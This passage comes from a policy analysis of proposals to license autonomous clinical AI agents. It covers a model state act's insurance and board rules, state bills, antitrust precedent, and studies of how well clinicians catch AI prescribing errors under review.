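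The act does more to ensure that injured patients get paid. Companies must carry malpractice insurance, and the act gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example. The August text adds that coverage must reflect how many patients the agent sees. This matters because if an agent issued a million renewals a year and one in 100,000 caused $500,000 of harm, the ten injuries would cost $5 million, more than the $3 million in the example. Companies must also post a bond of at least $50,000 and keep insurance in place for claims that arrive after they close.

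In return, the act caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the trial period, except in cases such as gross negligence. The cap would hurt retired patients most, because they have no lost wages to claim. Still, they would have much better protection than under Doctronic's original terms of service, which limited most claims to $200.

### Who sits on the new board

In the institute's January version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, a new independent board would issue the licences. The August version gives that job to the director of the state's licensing division and makes the board mostly advisory.

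| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 11 | 9 |
| Clinicians | One physician, one nurse, one pharmacist and one psychologist | Four clinicians from any licensed profession |
| Other reserved seats | A hospital representative, an ethicist and a member of the public | A member of the public |
| At-large experts, in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety | Four | Four |
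| Who issues and revokes licences | The board | The division's director |
| Votes needed to restrict AI providers by rule | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |

The governor appoints all the members and can remove them at any time. Under the August text, any number of the four clinicians could be physicians, from none to all four.

The board's one real power is its two-thirds vote, which is required for any rule that materially restricts AI providers. The director can loosen a rule without any vote. On August's nine-member board, a restriction needs six votes. The clinicians and the public member have only five between them, so the four at-large experts can block it by voting together. They have the same power on the January board, where a restriction needs eight votes and the other members have seven.

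The at-large experts need not come from the AI industry, so a governor could appoint four patient safety researchers. But neither version stops the governor from appointing people who work for licensed companies or own shares in them, and a company's medical director could take one of the clinicians' seats. A state's general ethics laws might prevent some of these appointments.

The act also bars other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed agent. A pharmacy board, for instance, probably could not require pharmacists to call a patient's clinic before filling a prescription that an agent renewed. Boards could still discipline their own licence holders for misconduct, unless it stemmed solely from the agent's lawful operation.

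Some of the August changes weaken the regulator's ability to investigate. Both texts require a company to keep a copy of every version of its agent for two years, so that investigators can rerun a case. The August text exempts components the company cannot access, such as another developer's language model. If that model made the decision, investigators may be unable to rerun the case. Other changes are stricter. In the January text, a provisional licence would normally last at most two years, but the August text makes two years the standard minimum.

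### What happened to the bills

FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) shows that Idaho's version of the bill went to the House business committee on 25 March, the day it was introduced, with no later action. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which wanted less regulation, marked the bill down for creating a new board with extensive power over the market. Objections like this may help explain why the institute later made the board advisory and began offering a version without one.

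The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* follows the January text closely and has the same 11 seats. It would have applied the state's existing cap on non-economic malpractice damages and allowed fines of up to $1,000 per violation per day. Two differences in wording could have mattered a lot:

- **Ear infections.** Supervised AI needed a licence for conditions that were "both chronic and noncritical", or both critical and time-sensitive. An ordinary ear infection is neither, so the bill did not clearly require a licence to treat one under supervision. The August model text closes this gap.
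- **Physician review.** The model act lets high-need patients bypass limits on location and numbers. Iowa's bill let them bypass *any* restriction the board had placed on the agent, which on a literal reading included physician review. An agent could have skipped that review for a patient with two chronic conditions and a physician's referral.

House lawmakers advanced the bill on 24 March, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), but it never became law.

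The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and businesses that produces model bills, has since posted a draft nearly identical to the August text, titled *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC posts drafts before its task forces vote on them, so the posting is not an endorsement.

### Clinicians' objections and the sponsors' replies

At the Iowa hearing, Dennis Tibben of the Iowa Independent Physician Group argued that existing licensing boards already update their rules as medicine changes. Tibben also wanted a person with health care training to act as a safety check, especially while the technology is so new. A lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, the only speaker in favour, said autonomous AI could help fill gaps in underserved areas.

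These positions are closer than they sound. The model act lets a state require human review during the trial period, and Tibben's wording did not limit the check to physicians. But the act would let the routine check end once an agent had met its benchmarks, while Tibben did not describe any evidence that would justify removing it.

The institute's main reply to safety concerns is that people already use unregulated health apps, whose makers need no malpractice insurance, so licensing would be an improvement. This is a good argument for licensing apps that give advice. It is weaker for an L3 licence, which would bring insurance but also let apps send prescriptions to pharmacies, which unlicensed apps cannot do.

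Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the physician Azra Bihorac, objects that a state can question and discipline a doctor, whereas under the act it could punish only the company. The software would make the decision, and the only physician involved would be shielded from liability. Having no one who can explain a decision is a serious concern, particularly if nobody can rerun the model. But a fine or a lost licence may have a wider effect than disciplining a physician, because the company can correct every copy of its agent.

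The AMA began using the word "licence" in October. Its framework defines licensure as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", and explicitly not as a licence to practise medicine. An agent permitted only to renew prescriptions for 50 named drugs might do the same work under either kind of licence, but the AMA's version would make it harder for a company to treat the licence as a general right to practise, with a presumption in its favour.

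### The North Carolina dental board

Who a state puts on a licensing board affects whether the board's decisions can be challenged under federal antitrust law. The leading case is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Six of the North Carolina dental board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. In the early 2000s, salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also urged mall operators to consider evicting the kiosks. The businesses closed,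 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with unfair competition.

The Court rejected, by six votes to three, the board's argument that it was immune from antitrust law because it was a state agency. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the paperwork, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a participant in the market. The state must actually carry out this supervision.

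Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the board was plainly part of the state and warned that courts would struggle to decide how many practising members it takes to control a board. FTC staff later advised that fewer than half could be enough.

Even when a board loses immunity under the dental ruling, a challenger must still prove that its restriction violates antitrust law. The ruling also does not apply to legislatures. It would not have helped Opternative, because South Carolina's legislature passed the law against online vision tests.

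### A board of physicians or a board of AI companies

Suppose a state gives physicians five of the nine seats on an AI board with full regulatory powers, and the board bans agents that renew prescriptions. Those physicians may charge for renewal visits, so they would be in much the same position as the North Carolina dentists. They could argue that the board regulates AI companies, an occupation they do not belong to. A court might accept that, but the Supreme Court was worried about people using state power against their own competitors, as these physicians would be. The state could reduce the risk by having an official with no medical practice review the evidence for the ban and giving that official the power to overturn it.

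The issue arises much less with Utah's medical board, because it can only advise on the pilots. The August model text also gives licensing decisions to a state official.

If employees of AI companies held the five seats, they could demand a test so expensive that only their employers could afford it. A startup could then challenge them on the same grounds as the FTC challenged the dentists. But they might be more tempted to demand too little. For example, they could vote down a rule requiring a recent kidney test before an agent renews lisinopril. That would endanger patients without shutting out any competitor, so antitrust law would do little to prevent it.

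The Cicero Institute treats capture mainly as something professions do, and presents the two-thirds rule as the protection against it. Stigler's theory applies just as well to AI companies, which are few and well funded and have much to gain from lenient rules. The model act would cap some of the damages they pay and stop insurers from refusing to cover a service solely because an AI company provides it. The institute tells legislators that the act gives investors "the certainty they need to deploy capital".

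The regulator could also come to depend on the companies for money, since the act funds its work largely from their fees. Many medical boards also rely on fees, but theirs come from thousands of clinicians. If only five AI companies held licences and paid equal fees, revoking one licence would cost the regulator a fifth of its fee income.

A company with a licence would be harder to remove than Doctronic, whose contract Utah's AI office can end at will. Under the act, a company that loses its licence is entitled to a formal hearing and can appeal to a court. Human clinicians have similar rights, and a company that has invested heavily in a safe product deserves some protection from a hostile official. But the state would need the power to suspend an agent immediately while the hearing went ahead.

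A legislature that favors a mixed board could fix several of these problems without giving physicians control. It could exclude anyone with a financial stake in a licensed company from the board, and apply the same voting rule to loosening restrictions as to tightening them. Physicians who sell competing services might also have to sit out some votes. The board would lose some expertise, but it could still ask those people for advice.

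### Licensing with a supervisor

Academic proposals tend to keep a human supervisor in place. Bressman, Shachar and Stern propose licensing AI the way states license supervised practitioners, such as physician assistants. Each agent would have a defined scope of practice and a clinician responsible for overseeing the agent. Shachar also wrote the earlier "physician extender" proposal with Morrell and Weiss.

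The comparison gives states familiar rules to adapt and ensures that a licensed person is responsible for the agent. It could also carry over those rules' weaknesses, including paid supervisors who do little more than sign. Such a licence would need to specify what the supervisor does, and the state would still have to choose which professions qualify.

A proposal from the University of Pennsylvania would have a federal office certify that an agent is competent and let each state decide what the agent can do and who has to supervise it. Medicine already works roughly like this, with national exams and state licences. The split makes even more sense for software, because the same agent can work in every state and 50 agencies would otherwise repeat the same tests. A small state is also unlikely to have the staff to test an agent properly.

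But a national certificate would not settle who should supervise an agent. Nurse practitioners take national certification exams, and states still disagree about whether they need physician oversight. An agent could pass the federal test and then work unsupervised in Utah, under a pharmacist in Idaho and under a physician in Texas. Those differences might be useful if states compared the results, but they might equally reflect which profession lobbied most effectively.

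In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced a narrower proposal in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act. According to ABC News, it would amend federal drug law so that AI with both state and FDA approval could count as a practitioner. The bill would not create a board and would leave supervision to the states. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

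H.R. 238 and the Cicero act both treat AI as a potential prescriber, but their requirements differ. H.R. 238 appears to require FDA clearance, which a company with a Class B licence would have. A company with only a Class A licence would not, so its agent could be a licensed provider in its own state and still not count as a prescriber under the federal bill.

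## What human reviewers catch

Almost every rule and proposal for supervising clinical AI relies on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Google tested that assumption in 2025 with physicians as supervisors, and other researchers have put deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether clinicians accept them. Most of these experiments used a single profession, so researchers know far more about how clinicians review AI than about which profession does it best.

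### Google's oversight study

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, under a rule against giving patients individual medical advice. AMIE took each patient's history by text, wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician later read all of this on one screen and edited whatever seemed wrong. The physician could then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation instead, which makes this a form of prior review.

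Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to leave any advice to the reviewer. Twenty primary care physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history. A separate group of physicians, helped by automatic scoring, then judged the cases before and after review.

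| Share of cases | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual medical advice during the conversation | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

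The last row matters most for supervision. The reviewers improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved more diagnoses when a human had taken the history, with 10 improved for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 for the physicians.

The reviewers improved AMIE's follow-up plans and consistently corrected fabricated details in its output. They also added warnings and moved some patients to more urgent care, which the rating scales captured poorly. AMIE's diagnoses were already better, so a reviewer's change could more easily make them worse than improve them. The reviewers had no training for the task and could not question the patient. Still, the study undermines the assumption that an experienced physician's approval makes an AI's decision better.

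Reviewing AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a physician who could do 30 consultations a day could review 50 of AMIE's. The gain is useful but small compared with what an agent could do without prior review. AMIE's long notes are probably part of the reason the gain wasn't larger. They took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' notes, and the reviewers found the work demanding.

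Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on most measures. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because the task was unfamiliar and the physicians were used to discussing a diagnosis as they took a history. The physicians also had less experience on average. The study compared how well these groups did the work, but it could not compare how well different professions check it, because all the reviewers were physicians. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

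### Comparing professions as reviewers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing what different professions catch when they review the same AI's decisions. The closest is a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel and showed each of them 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong.

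The participants rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones. Nine physicians are too few to compare with the nurses, and the researchers did not check anyone's licence. Registered nurses don't usually make diagnoses, so nurse practitioners might do much better.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* studies only pharmacists, who use software to help check that the pills in a bottle match the label. Their accuracy at that task is a poor guide to whether they would spot unsafe prescription renewals better than physicians.

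### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This half scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The training didn't prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

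Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an answer from an AI that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 48 instances, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 instances where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

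These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged the citation more favorably. Even so, a reviewer may look less closely at a renewal if the agent cites a guideline for it.

More experienced reviewers are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. An agent that got its first few hundred renewals right would earn trust in much the same way.

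Physicians did far better in an intensive care simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to choose drug doses for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then showed them doses supposedly recommended by an AI and asked whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had already chosen their own dose, and nobody hurried them. Juniors did about as well as seniors and asked for a second opinion more often.

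The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. That was tolerable in a simulation where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, but harmful renewals are probably much rarer. If 2 in every 1,000 renewals were dangerous and reviewers behaved like these physicians, they would stop one or two dangerous renewals and about 290 safe ones. Routine renewals are easier to judge than doses for sepsis, so reviewers should raise fewer false alarms. But a clinic would still have good reason to press them to stop fewer renewals.

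Experiments with planted errors also exaggerate how often clinicians are given wrong advice. In a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 readings, a pathologist was less accurate because they adopted the AI's error.

Physicians sometimes agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake on their own, not because they defer to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and the physician gave the same diagnosis in 29 of them. When the researchers hid the suggestions, physicians still gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations. The difference between the two conditions could be chance. A physician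 who would have made the same mistake alone is unlikely to catch it in the AI's work, even if she reads carefully.

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had given a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. Telling every reviewer to be more suspicious would encourage this mistake.

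Directing suspicion at particular cases seems to work better. In another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so these physicians reviewed better partly because other software had checked the advice first.

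### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who replaces the AI's answer with her own whenever they disagree makes the final answers only as accurate as her own. If the AI is right 95% of the time and she is right 85% of the time, the final answers are right 85% of the time. To improve on the AI, she has to be right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer, and they seldom seem to have caught its errors. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they then accepted its answer and 32% of the time when they rejected it, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases they got wrong. Even the professors were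 right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected its answer.

The pattern is similar for broader medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Experts rated which actions would help or harm each patient. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with an AI's help than without, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

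The physicians often left out good suggestions from the AI. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the AI's. The physicians therefore knew things that the AI had missed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials in which physicians working with an AI had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

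More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. A reviewer can easily miss these because nothing on the page looks wrong. If an agent never asks the woman on lisinopril about painkillers, her renewal looks like a safe one. A nurse practitioner who works through a fixed list of questions, or a pharmacist who can open the clinic's record, might catch an omission that a more expert physician would miss by reading only the agent's summary.

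A reviewer who is weaker than the AI overall can still improve its decisions if she has different information or makes different mistakes. The same applies to software reviewers. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's answers. This helped only when a strong model did the final review, and models from different companies did better than models from the same company. A company could have such a model read every renewal and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

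### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though in Elish's version the person protects the technology.

Sign-off can easily leave a clinician with the power to refuse a harmful decision but little chance of recognizing it. A physician might approve 60 renewals an hour for an agent that makes a harmful decision once in 500 cases. She would have a minute for each renewal, see only what the agent collected and be unable to change its rules. She would meet a harmful decision about once every eight hours, after hundreds of harmless ones. If she missed it, the record would show that a licensed physician had approved it.

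*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from interviews with 20 people who develop, study or use clinical AI. One participant said that surgeons may distrust a tool because "they are on the hook". The paper says that under American malpractice law, physicians can be responsible both for following an AI's harmful advice and for ignoring its good advice. Meanwhile, the developer can call its system a mere tool, and the hospital can point to what the developer promised. Only one of the 20 was a nurse practitioner, so the interviews offer little evidence about whether other professions feel equally exposed.

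A profession that asks to supervise AI agents would also take on this exposure. Its members could reduce it by insisting on enough time for each case, access to the patient's record and the right to refuse without losing pay.

### What prescribers want from an agent

Many of the prescribers questioned by LaRocco and colleagues seem to see this risk. Fewer than a quarter supported letting an agent refill even low-risk drugs without sign-off for uncomplicated patients, and only 14% supported this for patients with complex conditions. For high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less for both groups of patients.

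Of the respondents, 67% would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and escalated the case whenever its confidence fell below a set level. In the survey, this was called confidence-based escalation. It works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time.

Survey respondents compared the safety of two agents that escalate based on their confidence with an agent that never escalates. On a scale of one to five, where three meant "about the same", they gave the calibrated agent 3.7 and the uncalibrated one 2.1. They apparently thought escalation based on unreliable confidence would be worse than no escalation. Only 5% wanted the AI company to set the escalation threshold, but respondents did not agree on who should.

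They also wanted to see different things depending on why the agent was unsure. If several drugs would be reasonable, 71% wanted a summary of the options, and only 15% wanted the agent to show only the patient's data, without a recommendation. If the agent had seen few similar patients in its training, 47% wanted only the data. Hiding the recommendation would prevent automation bias in those cases, because a reviewer can't defer to advice she hasn't seen.

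The survey then described four cases in which an agent's new prescription had caused a serious reaction. In all four, respondents put more responsibility on organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than on individuals. The gap was smallest when the agent had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed with it. But LaRocco and colleagues averaged the clinician's score with the patient's, and respondents consistently held the patient least responsible, so the comparison understates how much they blamed the clinician. One respondent wrote that if clinicians bore any responsibility, "then I would never want to use AI".

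LaRocco and colleagues found no meaningful differences in answers by experience, specialty or familiarity with AI, but they did not report a comparison by profession. With 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and 4 physician assistants, they could have detected only a large difference between professions. Most respondents also came from a single university hospital system.

An agent that escalates only low-confidence cases can miss errors caused by missing information. If its information omits a patient's ibuprofen use, it will approve lisinopril with high confidence. Someone still has to check cases that the agent did not flag.

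### How many renewals to check, and which ones

A clean record is limited evidence of safety when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers check 250 renewals, the number Utah now requires for each group of medicines before it relaxes review, and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.2%. After 1,000 clean reviews, the limit is about 0.3%, or 300 harmful renewals in every 100,000.

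Both limits assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful error they see. If they recognise only half, the limits double to about 2.4% and 0.6%. Planting known errors among the renewals would show how many the reviewers miss.

Sampled review can miss a problem entirely. If 0.2% of renewals are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of including at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 1,500. A rule that requires companies to check 10% of renewals each month would therefore catch problems more reliably at larger companies. A company with 1,000 renewals a month would check 100 and usually find no harmful ones, while one with 100,000 would check 10,000 and almost certainly see some.

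The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of reviewer. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 prescription renewals a month, of which 20 are harmful. Twelve of the 20 are among the 1,000 renewals that involve riskier drugs or patients, such as blood thinners or people with kidney disease. The table shows how many harmful renewals each of two reviewers of different ability would find in an average month.

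| Renewals checked | Reviewer who recognises 90% of errors | Reviewer who recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 100 from the riskier group | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 at random | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| All 1,000 in the riskier group | 10.8 | 7.2 |

Checking 100 random renewals a month, the better reviewer finds a harmful one about every six months and the weaker reviewer about every eight. If the weaker reviewer took her 100 from the riskier group instead, she would find four times as many as the better reviewer finds in a random sample. If physicians and pharmacists differed this much, in either direction, a state should want to know, but it would gain far more from changing which renewals they checked.

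Checking only the riskier group would miss eight of the 20 harmful renewals, which fall outside it. Targeting also requires the state to know in advance which renewals are riskier. A sensible plan would check most of the riskier renewals and a random share of the rest, which would also allow an estimate of the agent's overall error rate.

Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. Tests on invented patients can find some of these failures before the agent treats anyone. A hundred test cases of pregnant women on lisinopril would quickly show whether the agent refuses to renew it, while a random sample of real renewals might not include such a patient for months.
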